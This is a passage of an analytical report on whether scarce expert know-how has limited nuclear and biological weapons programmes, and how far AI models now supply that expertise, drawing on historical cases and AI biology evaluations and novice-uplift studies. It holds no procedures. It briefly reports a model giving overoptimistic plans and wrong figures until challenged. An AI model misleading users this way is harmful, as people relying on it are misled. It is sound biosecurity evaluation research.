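Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that people with fissile material and readily available equipment could build a crude nuclear weapon. He later co-authored a more cautious analysis, which concluded that a terrorist group would need the direct participation of experts in several distinct fields and of someone with practical experience of handling the material. MacKenzie and Spinardi preferred the later account but could not rule out the earlier one. An AI model might supply some of the expertise but not the practical experience, and a group with one stolen batch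 would have little material to practise on.

Export controls also test know-how indirectly. Ouagrham-Gormley points out that they force a covert programme to buy from many suppliers, so it ends up with parts that do not fit together well. The extra research this requires exposes gaps in the programme's knowledge and can delay or stop the programme. A good technical adviser might help with this sort of mismatch, in which case export controls would still block purchases but cause less trouble afterwards.

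### Sceptics in 2025 and 2026

Several specialists have kept to this position as the models improved. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, written after July 2025, accepts that AI can be a concern for biological weapons but says "that possibility remains distant." Sundaram cites a March 2025 report from the US National Academies, which found that AI tools for biological design do not necessarily make it easier to turn a computer file into a physical organism. That finding concerns specialised design software rather than chatbots, so it does not establish how much a chatbot could help with laboratory work.

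In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, September 2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina and her colleague Claire Dillavou accept that AI now speeds up work that used to take years of training, but they expect physical laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. They discuss five cases in which Anthropic found people using its Claude models for dangerous biological research and banned the accounts. They think the models only helped people acquire knowledge faster, which does not remove the need for physical work.

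That answer is more convincing for an amateur than for some of the users in those cases. One of the projects may have had links to a state or military research group, according to the same article. Such a group would probably already have laboratories and trained staff, so the need for physical work would hinder it much less. Jetelina and Dillavou themselves say it is an open question how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts.

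Some older sceptical arguments assumed that the models were poor, and these have not held up. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article relied on a British intelligence assessment from July 2023 that compared AI to an extremely junior analyst. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a December 2024 review by researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere, which found no immediate risk from the models of the time and cited an OpenAI exercise among its evidence. By April 2025 OpenAI had changed its assessment and said its models were approaching a high level of risk. The arguments about hands-on skill, materials and local conditions have held up better because they don't depend on the models giving bad answers.

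### Machines in place of hands

If the remaining barrier is physical, a machine might remove it. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera describes biology as closer to an apprenticeship than to book learning, with skills learned through years of supervised failure. But even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI that had learned from thousands of experiments, could eventually make this expertise transferable.

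They did not think this had happened yet. Drug companies and wealthy laboratories already run automated systems, but experts have to calibrate each system for a particular sequence of work and recalibrate it for each new one, so a novice could not simply buy a machine and start. Iraq's experience with advanced equipment supports this, and a robot moved to another building may run into the same local differences that defeated the Belgian researcher.

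Some practitioners think the skill was never that rare. A reader who has worked with DNA told Olvera that her essay exaggerated, and that ordinary coordination and first-year university knowledge are enough for most tasks. SecureBio similarly argues that basic laboratory skill is common. If they are right, automation matters less for simple procedures, which many people could already do, than for long or delicate work.

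Remote laboratories challenge the sceptics more than robots for sale do. Customers of a "cloud laboratory" send instructions over the internet, and the laboratory's machines carry out the experiment. This largely removes the difficulty of moving a method to a new place, because the work happens where somebody has already made the method succeed. Vogel reports that others have named such laboratories as a possible future route to producing weapons on demand, though she does not endorse the prediction.

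For now, customers of automated laboratories, such as the one in Shanghai, depend on staff who can refuse an order. Olvera argues that no legitimate automated laboratory would perform the most dangerous steps, and that a customer who outsourced one part of a project would still have to complete the rest. She assumes these laboratories will be properly regulated, which she considers likely, but acknowledges that the rules are not yet in place. Until they are, each laboratory's operator decides whether and how to screen customers.

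## Whether a shortage of experts held back past weapons programmes

AI assistants can weaken only the protection that a shortage of experts provided. If past weapons programmes failed because they lacked material, money or competent managers, easier access to expertise would not have made them succeed. The evidence is patchy because the historical cases are few and mostly secret, but it suggests that missing know-how held back biological weapons more than nuclear ones.

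### Factories that had the instructions

When the Soviet Union moved biological weapons from design institutes to factories, the factories had nearly everything they needed except the designers. Ouagrham-Gormley describes the anthrax case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the plant took five years to produce the weapon. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work with them. Even then, adapting the process to the site took another three years of testing, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

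If those three years fall within the five, as seems likely, the missing people account for about two years of delay. The plant spent the other three on local trial and error that even the designers could not have helped it avoid. An AI adviser as good as the designers might therefore have saved about two years, or somewhat more if it also made the testing more efficient.

The Soviet Union had many biologists. Kenneth Alibek, a former senior manager of its biological weapons programme, estimated that about 70,000 scientists and technicians worked on these weapons, according to *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article by the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Stepnogorsk, however, needed the small group who had already made this particular weapon. A government that counts degrees or clearances may badly overestimate how many people have the expertise that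 matters. But the Soviet state could order the designers to travel, so the shortage delayed the work without stopping it.

### A rich cult without experienced staff

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had no such designers, but it had most other resources. Teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh puts its membership at 20,000 to 40,000 at its peak and its wealth in March 1995 at about $1.5 billion. It recruited scientists and engineers, though most were young and had little experience. Rosenau (2001) notes in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that the biological work failed despite the cult's impressive resources and dedicated personnel.

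The cult's chemists did better than its biologists, and the comparison is useful because both efforts had the same leaders, money and secrecy. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed leading members of the cult, some of them on death row. The team's report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), covers both programmes. When its first edition came out, Danzig said that a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was a virologist, and experience with viruses does not automatically carry over to bacteria.

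This case is probably the best historical evidence that a shortage of experience protects people. It is also close to the situation where an AI adviser might help most, because the cult had premises, money, patience and a scientist working just outside his own field.

However, Aum also made mistakes that had little to do with biology. Philipp Bleek, a specialist in weapons proliferation, concludes in NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that bungling contributed as much to the failure as the difficulty of the task did. A careless group can ignore a model's advice to check its work. Bleek's separate brief, *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, adds that repeated failures did not deter the cult. That counts somewhat against Ouagrham-Gormley's view that scientists persist mainly when they have seen others succeed. A group this persistent might have learned a good deal from better advice.

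The case of one cult cannot establish a general rule, and Bleek counts only one other non-state group or person known to have attempted anything comparable, the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters.

### A bomb design from open sources

The best-known evidence against the importance of scarce expertise comes from nuclear weapons. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked recently qualified physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. The laboratory named the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that an unknown number of further countries would acquire the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that collects declassified government records, has published a redacted version of the results.

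Three physicists took part, and two of them, David Dobson and Robert Selden, finished the work. They could use the open literature and get unclassified help with computing. The committee that supervised them communicated only in writing, so that nobody would give anything away through facial expressions. The laboratory expected the project to last a year, but it took about three years and, according to the records, three "man years" of effort.

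In April 1967 the physicists submitted their design for a hypothetical test. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The State Department called the design workable in an announcement.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes a critique by two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, whose own calculations disagreed with the young physicists' figures. They thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The historian Alex Wellerstein found nothing in the main report to show that anyone except the designers expected the weapon to work as planned. Outsiders can't settle whether it would have worked, because censors have removed much of the text and nobody built the weapon.

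The participants were also not typical physicists. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. Livermore hired selectively, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. But that quarter still contained far more people than the fifty to seventy good designers whom MacKenzie's interviewees counted. If the design was sound, the experiment shows that a government could not have controlled basic design ability by watching only experienced designers.

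The laboratory gave the newcomers Q clearances because, under American law, any weapon design they produced would be secret from the moment they thought of it. The clearances could stop them from sharing their design, but not other people from working it out in a library.

An AI model would presumably have shortened the reading and caught some mistakes, but it could not have saved much time, because the whole design effort took only three person-years. Wellerstein's *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) stresses that a paper design is still far from producing the material and assembling a weapon without a fatal accident. Britain's effort to copy the Nagasaki bomb took five years even with Los Alamos veterans on hand, which supports his point.

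### Nuclear material

According to the experiment's records, the imaginary country's plutonium production facilities would cost roughly $60 million in the prices of the time, and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs, as the most significant barrier to nuclear proliferation. Aum tried to get around this barrier by buying a finished weapon in Russia, and also tried to recruit nuclear scientists there, without success.

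Nuclear expertise still matters, because producing the material takes expertise of its own, as Iraq found. But the people who know how to run an enrichment plant work in large organisations, and inspectors and satellites can look for signs of these, such as buildings, suppliers and electricity use. A biological programme can be much smaller, so its staff may be the only part that is easy to notice.

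These cases suggest that AI could weaken controls based on scarce expertise more in biology than in nuclear design. Lack of experience delayed the Soviet biological weapons programme and contributed to Aum's failure, whereas the newcomers in the Nth Country Experiment may have been able to design a nuclear weapon from published sources. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet factories and Aum had to make weapons that worked, while the physicists in the experiment only had to describe one. If they had tried to build it, they might have had problems similar to those at Stepnogorsk.

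### The feared Soviet brain drain

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 was a much larger test of controls on people. Soviet weapons institutes cut staff pay or stopped it, and Western officials feared that scientists would sell their services to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or a terrorist group. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told Congress in 1992 that he was particularly worried about "bioweaponeers", whose skills had no civilian counterpart.

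Nobody knew how many such people there were. The National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996), part of a report from the US National Academies, estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 scientists, engineers and technicians formed the core of Russian research on weapons of mass destruction, and that another 40,000 to 50,000 had knowledge that might interest a hostile state.

Data on emigration from Russia in the early 1990s were poor, but they did not show a mass departure of scientists. Slightly more than 2,000 science workers of all educational levels left each year from 1990 through 1993. Of the about 35,000 people who emigrated in the last six months of 1992, 67 held a candidate degree, roughly equivalent to a PhD, and seven held the higher Russian doctorate. These figures do not show which emigrants had worked on weapons, and they omit scientists on temporary contracts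 abroad. At one large physics institute, about 100 of the 1,200 scientists were abroad on such contracts at any given time. Russian statisticians called the origin of the more sensational numbers in the press "a mystery".

Many more people left science but stayed in Russia than emigrated. Russia's research institutes employed close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991, and 650,000 to 750,000 by 1994. Institute directors told the National Research Council's committee that many of their best people had gone into ordinary business. This unplanned move out of science may have done more to prevent proliferation in the 1990s than any government measure.

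Some experts did go to countries of concern. Tucker reports that about 300 former staff of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian arm of the Soviet biological programme, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but that no one knew how many had reached countries of concern. In 1998 Russian scientists told the New York Times that Iran was offering up to $5,000 a month, more than they earned in a year. Most had refused, but at least five of their colleagues had accepted. In *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (2002), a master's thesis based on published material, Shalkovskyi concludes that chemical and biological experts left "to a very limited degree" and that Iran and Syria hired some of them.

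Tucker thinks the mass exodus did not happen partly because few Russians wanted to leave their families and live in a foreign culture. Demand for their expertise may also have been lower than people assumed. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a leading biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoirs that he was so desperate for work in 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow, but he apparently never heard back.

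Scientists could also share their know-how without emigrating. Tucker suspected that some were "moonlighting by modem", advising foreign programmes by email and fax. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift towards training foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998, for example, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on security grounds.

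Emailed advice from a veteran weapons scientist resembles the help people now fear from an AI assistant, except that the veteran had done the work. Knowing how much such advice helped would show how well text alone can convey this kind of experience, but there seems to be no public evidence on this.

### What the grants bought

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) was the main Western response to the brain drain. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded it, and it opened in Moscow in March 1994. It paid weapons scientists for peaceful work and also aimed to support basic research and Russia's move to a market economy, according to *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998). By mid-1998 it had funded 593 projects worth nearly $175 million.

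By about 2011 the total had passed $850 million, across 2,700 projects and some 76,000 scientists, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. That is roughly $11,000 per scientist over seventeen years, including equipment and overheads. By then Russia had announced that it would leave, saying that most Soviet-era scientists had retired or died.

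The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) found that the International Science and Technology Center had met its main objective of giving weapons scientists work outside weapons programmes. The center had supported about 12,500 scientists and engineers, on average for half their time. Members of the council's committee visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists, who they thought were less likely to emigrate, except perhaps to Europe or the United States.

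The committee could judge whether the center provided peaceful work much better than whether it prevented the sale of secrets. In its conclusion, published by the National Academies, the committee admitted that the center could not stop determined espionage and that "one or two 'Klaus Fuchs's'" could do damage. Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed bomb secrets to a Soviet programme that already had excellent physicists. His case also shows that the value of an expert's help depends on who receives it. If Stepnogorsk needed a whole visiting team, a single emigrant joining a weak programme might achieve very little.

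Auditors soon found that the donors could see little of what the weapons scientists were doing. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) reports that about 6,500 senior weapons scientists worked on American-funded projects at the Moscow center and its Ukrainian counterpart in 2000. Estimates of the total number of such scientists ran from 30,000 to 75,000, so the projects reached between 9% and 22% of them. Three quarters of the participants spent four and a half months or less on the projects, and the agreements did not let auditors ask what they did with the rest of their time. Four biological institutes under Russia's defence ministry had never submitted a proposal.

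The US Department of Energy ran a parallel programme with worse problems. Robert Robinson of the GAO told Congress that 54% of the 6,453 people paid under a sample of 97 projects had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction (Robinson 2008, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*). About 15% were born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors interviewed said the money helped them recruit, hire and keep younger scientists.

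This criticism is serious because the programme may have helped to replenish the expertise it was meant to contain. Its defenders could answer that a young scientist on a Western-funded project is at least visible to the West and doing civilian work. The online version of GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) records that the department later reviewed the programme and decided that it still served American interests. The department also cancelled two projects at an institute of possible concern and began phasing out more than 50 at lower-priority institutes. By 2011 the programme's only official performance measure was the share of costs that others paid.

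### Asking the scientists

Deborah Ball of Livermore and the sociologist Theodore Gerber asked Russian scientists directly whether they would consider working in a "rogue" state, and a fifth said they would (Ball and Gerber 2005, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*). *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a conference paper on the same survey, gives the sample as 602 physicists, biologists and chemists and lists the states as North Korea, Iran, Syria and Iraq.

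The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture by Ball, reports that Russian scientists who had received a Western grant were about half as likely to consider moving as those who had applied unsuccessfully or never applied (12% against 25%). Ball concluded that "the programs work."

The difference is large, but the grants may not have caused all of it, because they were not awarded at random. Scientists who won Western grants probably already had better contacts and prospects in the West, which would make Iran less attractive to them with or without a grant. Comparing winners only with unsuccessful applicants would reduce this problem, but the lecture summary combines unsuccessful applicants with people who had never applied. The conference paper also reports that Russian grants made no difference to willingness. If money alone kept scientists at home,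 Russian grants would probably have reduced willingness too, so either contact with the West mattered or the two kinds of grant went to different kinds of people.

The survey had other weaknesses. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused the researchers access to its institutes, so the survey missed many of the nuclear scientists who worried Western governments most. The ISTC programme paid for the survey, which was meant to evaluate the programme's effects. People may also not answer such a question honestly, although it's hard to say in which direction that would skew the results.

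Scientists with a background in weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go than the others. Willingness was a poor guide to behaviour. If a fifth of the 10,000 to 20,000 people at the core of the Russian programmes felt the same way, between 2,000 and 4,000 of them would have considered going. The reported departures to Iran are closer to a handful. Even if the true number was twenty times higher, most of those willing to go stayed, because of family, lack of offers, the Russian security services or the grants.

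This is why the success of such programmes is so hard to prove. Suppose 20 experts would have sold their services over a decade without grants, and the grants persuaded 10 of them not to. Halving the number would be a considerable achievement, but an intelligence agency that had heard of five cases could not tell whether the true number was 10 or 20, let alone what it would have been otherwise. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) told Congress that these programmes had difficulty "conclusively demonstrating" that they prevented the spread of expertise. Alessi and Lehman conceded that "some people have their price," though they admired the ISTC.

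The grants probably did some good for little money. But they are weak evidence that a shortage of experts protected anyone, because we don't know what would have happened if thousands of weapons scientists had gone abroad.

### Experts who were already inside

Two of the worst known failures of controls on people involved no brain drain. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the European uranium enrichment company. He took home knowledge of Urenco's suppliers and designs for the centrifuges it used to enrich uranium, and Pakistan built an enrichment programme around those designs. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and he confessed on television in 2004.

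Khan's career shows how much harm one person can do, but also how much the customer still has to contribute. Pakistan had a determined government and trained engineers, and it got the bomb. Libya bought designs and a lot of equipment from Khan's network, but was still far from a weapon when it gave up its programme in 2003. It lacked many of the people needed to use what it had bought, so it may be a better example than Pakistan of a country that a patient technical adviser could have helped. However, Khan also sold components, which an AI assistant cannot supply.

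The other failure, if the FBI is right, was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Academies panel reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from, and some of Ivins's colleagues never accepted his guilt.

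If Ivins was the attacker, one experienced man with access to a good laboratory did what Aum, a cult with about $1.5 billion, could not. We would expect this if experience is the scarce ingredient, though Ivins also had suitable material and equipment, and his aims were presumably far smaller than Aum's. If he was innocent, nobody can say how much training the attacker had, and the comparison is of little use.

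Neither Ivins nor Khan needed an AI model, because each already had the expertise and a job that brought him close to what he needed. Advice that was easier for outsiders to get would not have made these failures more likely. It could, however, make an insider with access but less skill more dangerous, and not everyone who works in a sensitive building has the expertise these two had.

### Killing the experts

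Killing experts is the harshest way to limit access to their expertise. Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists and engineers during its war with Iran in June 2025, according to Joshua Zarka, its ambassador to France. He told the Associated Press that losing the whole group would set Iran's programme back by a number of years.

Independent analysts doubted that the loss would be decisive. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official who worked on non-proliferation, told the agency that the blueprints would survive and that the next generation of doctoral students could work things out. Pavel Podvig, who studies nuclear forces, thought that the material mattered most and that the rest was reasonably well known. Iran's earlier history partly supports their view. Assassins killed several of its nuclear scientists from 2010 onwards, but the country later enriched uranium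 to 60%, close to the level usual for weapons.

Zarka was defending his own government's policy, so he had reason to stress the damage. But the students Fitzpatrick mentioned would still have to learn whatever the dead scientists had never written down, and the American designers thought such learning took five to ten years even with veterans to teach it. The effect of the killings is also nearly impossible to separate from that of the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in the same month. If enough of Iran's material and equipment survived, the loss of experienced people could matter a great deal for a few years, and good technical advice from another source would be most useful during that time.

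## What models know, and what novices do with them on a computer

An AI model can stand in for an absent expert only if its advice is roughly as good as the expert's. In biology, published tests suggest that the leading models reached this standard during 2024 and 2025, at least for problems that someone can describe in writing or photograph. It is less clear that novices can make full use of the advice. In a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, novices with models did far better than novices with only the internet, but usually worse than the models did alone.

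### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, built the best-known of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test. They wanted to measure the advice that a scientist gets from colleagues when an experiment fails, which is mostly weak tacit knowledge. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how they recruited virologists with almost six years of research experience on average, 68 of whom wrote more than 500 questions about problems from their own laboratories. Other virologists reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. The team then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The questions cover methods that could be used for good or harm, but leave out general laboratory technique and some material that SecureBio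 judged too hazardous.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, explains the scoring. Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements about it, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about one time in sixteen and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand.

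This strict marking helps explain why the specialists did so badly. SecureBio gave 36 virologists questions that matched the areas they had named as their strengths, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in the spring of 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions that each of them had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, also scored higher than the median specialist, but nobody knew this at the time because the test did not yet exist. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports how 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 did on eight biology tests. The top score on the text-only virology questions more than quadrupled over that period.

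Scores have kept rising since, but more slowly. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its 2026 release and found that it outscored every specialist who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. The table adds later scores from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI, and Anthropic, which published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

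| Who answered | Date | Score | Share of specialists outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own areas | before May 2025 | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | all |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | all |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% | |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | |

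The testers used somewhat different settings, so a gap of two or three points means little. OpenAI's figure for Astra is low partly because the model refused to answer some questions. Counting every refusal as correct would raise it to 63.1%, which OpenAI treats as an upper limit.

The test marks an answer correct if it matches what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio had expected individual specialists to identify that consensus more often than they did. It thinks the models do better because they have absorbed scattered remarks from many specialists. If so, asking a model is more like asking a whole department than consulting one adviser. But the specialists' average score of 22% could also mean that some questions have more than one defensible answer. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which the models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and it wasn't sure how to measure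 progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

Despite that doubt, a scientist with this kind of problem would probably get better advice from a 2026 model than from a randomly chosen virologist. SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched their own performance would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. None was using one in their work at the time.

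### Rarer knowledge and other tests

The virology test covers standard methods that many laboratories use every day, so thousands of people have at least part of this knowledge. SecureBio's World-Class Bio is more relevant to the concern about scarce experts. Its 96 questions cover subjects that SecureBio judges only a handful of specialists in the world know well, and the model has to write its answers instead of choosing from a list. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, more than any human expert who took the test. However, the SecureBio scientists who spent time talking with it still thought it needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

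The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, keeps its questions private, so models are much less likely to have memorised the answers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. On more than 280 open-ended biology questions, people with relevant doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. But AISI says knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the support that a researcher with a doctorate can give in a laboratory.

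OpenAI's own results are more mixed than the virology scores suggest. The company uses four tests to judge whether a model could meaningfully help a novice, and says that GPT-6 Astra passed three. One of the three is a set of 60 unpublished questions about tacit knowledge, including some that only people who had tried the procedure could be expected to answer. Astra answered 63% of the 60 questions correctly, compared with 80% for the experts' most common answers. It passed only because OpenAI counted its many refusals as correct, which raised its score to 90%. Counting refusals this way is a sensible precaution, since a model that refuses may well know the answer, but a refusal is weaker evidence of expertise than a correct answer.

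Astra failed the fourth test, which describes mistakes in well-known published procedures. It scored 41%, while a scientist at the 80th percentile of a group of 19 scored 54%. Yet it passed a similar test built from procedures that scientists had written down from their own work and never put online (48% against 36%). If the model mostly repeated what it had read, we would expect the opposite. One plausible explanation is that the scores depend a good deal on how the questions in each test were written and marked.

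OpenAI and Anthropic have both decided to act as though their models can help novices. OpenAI says laboratory studies may yet change its conclusion, and Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with a basic technical background make such weapons.

### Novices with and without a model

The first experiments with people found little evidence that models helped them. In 2024 RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a model and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's trial with 100 participants that year found at most a mild gain from GPT-4, too small to rule out chance.

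Those models are now obsolete, and later studies found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the Scale AI and SecureBio study, in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity tasks, all on a computer. Some participants could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. The others could use ordinary web search but no AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

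Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after statistical adjustment, so they were still wrong more than four times out of five. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The ratio of the two accuracy rates is nearer 3.5. This is still a large effect, and the uncertainty range for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1, the value that would indicate no effect.

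Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without models. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%, experts 31.0% and novices without models 10.4%. The exception was a test of molecular biology methods, on which experts scored 32.5% and novices with models 25.3%.

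These comparisons favor the novices somewhat, because the experts had no AI. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except models and colleagues. In practice, experts can use chatbots too, so the study doesn't show that a novice with a model matches an expert with the same model. It is better evidence about controls that assume only experts can perform at an expert's level. Barring colleagues also limits any comparison between a model and a human adviser, because colleagues are one of the main resources experienced people rely on.

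The models alone usually did best. On the molecular biology test they scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices using them. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The paper suggests that the novices relied on the models too little, or in the wrong way. More than 80% tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. Ouagrham-Gormley's point was about untrained people and bad advice, but these novices probably rejected good advice as well as accepting bad.

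One of the eight sets, a long virology planning task, showed no gain. Novices with models scored 53.4% on average, slightly below the 58.2% of those without. Both groups had received the most important scientific paper, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the task tested their reading more than their ability to find information. If so, a good part of a model's usefulness to a beginner may be that it finds and selects the relevant source. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so I wouldn't give this one result much weight.

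The study also has weaknesses that matter for its headline figure. Only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, took the written and multiple-choice tests, although each answered many questions. Some participants had already worked on testing models or writing prompts, which makes them better at using models than most beginners. A few found some of the questions online.

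AISI found a gain of similar size when it asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those with only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, about 54% of the group with models would have done so. AISI used AI graders to judge feasibility, and confirmed a selection of AI-written plans in a real laboratory. A feasible plan is much more than a correct answer to a question, but someone still has to carry it out.

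### How these tests can mislead

Most of these tests give the model a well-posed problem. An experienced virologist has already noticed that something is wrong, decided which facts matter, and described them in the right vocabulary, and a beginner may do none of this. The virology test also narrows the search by listing possible statements, which a person in a real laboratory would not have. The Scale AI and SecureBio study has the same limit, because experts wrote the questions that the novices received.

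SecureBio partly accepts the objection, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where they get stuck, and that the test covers the problems people are most likely to get stuck on. This is reasonable for someone who knows they are stuck, but less so for a mistake that nobody notices until the experiment fails weeks later. AISI has tried to get closer to a beginner's situation with questions that combine a photograph and a short description, worded as a novice might word them. Until recently the models' replies were far worse than a doctoral student's, but in mid-2025 a model beat the experts on these questions too.

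A wrong answer also does more damage to a person who can't recognise it. When Anthropic had people try out Mythos 5.1, the model gave optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and then readily revised them. Some of its figures were guesses, and others were wrong by about a factor of ten. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while the others kept them in their plans. Novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio study also had trouble recognising wrong answers. When they said they were completely certain, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without models about 35%.

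Tests of single answers can also make models look less useful than they are, since a real user can report that the advice did not work and ask again. Suppose that a project runs into ten problems, and that a model has a 58% chance of solving each one at the first attempt. The chance that all ten first answers are right is only 0.4%. If the user can get a second answer after each failure, with the same chance of being right, the figure rises to 14%, and with a third answer to 46%. The true gain would be smaller, because a model that was wrong once will often repeat its mistake, and because failures use up time and material. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the scores of novices with models improved over time on most tasks, while those of the other group barely changed.

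SecureBio often tests models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their knowledge, so its scores can overstate what a member of the public would get. Claude Opus 4, for instance, refused more than 90% of the questions on the human pathogens test. Yet about 90% of the novices with access to models in the Scale AI and SecureBio study gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The paper's summary says that they "reported little difficulty", which is a stronger claim, since people may run into a refusal without mentioning it. The novices could also switch to another model, and only 11% of participants used Opus 4.

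When models scored below experts, developers could use such tests to argue that a model was fairly safe. That argument no longer works, according to an essay published by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, because models now beat experts on most of the tests, often within months of a test's release. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because it doesn't show what people can do with the model's answers. In a large laboratory trial in 2025, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a model, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong.

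## Laboratory trials with novices

Active Site, an American research nonprofit that measures how AI models affect laboratory skills, ran the trial in which so many participants never uploaded an image. The trial is the largest public test of whether beginners can physically carry out laboratory work that a model can explain to them. Access to models did not significantly raise the number who completed the main tasks, which surprised many experts and forecasters. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge matters, while others replied that the models of the time were not yet good enough to help.

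### Eight weeks without a teacher

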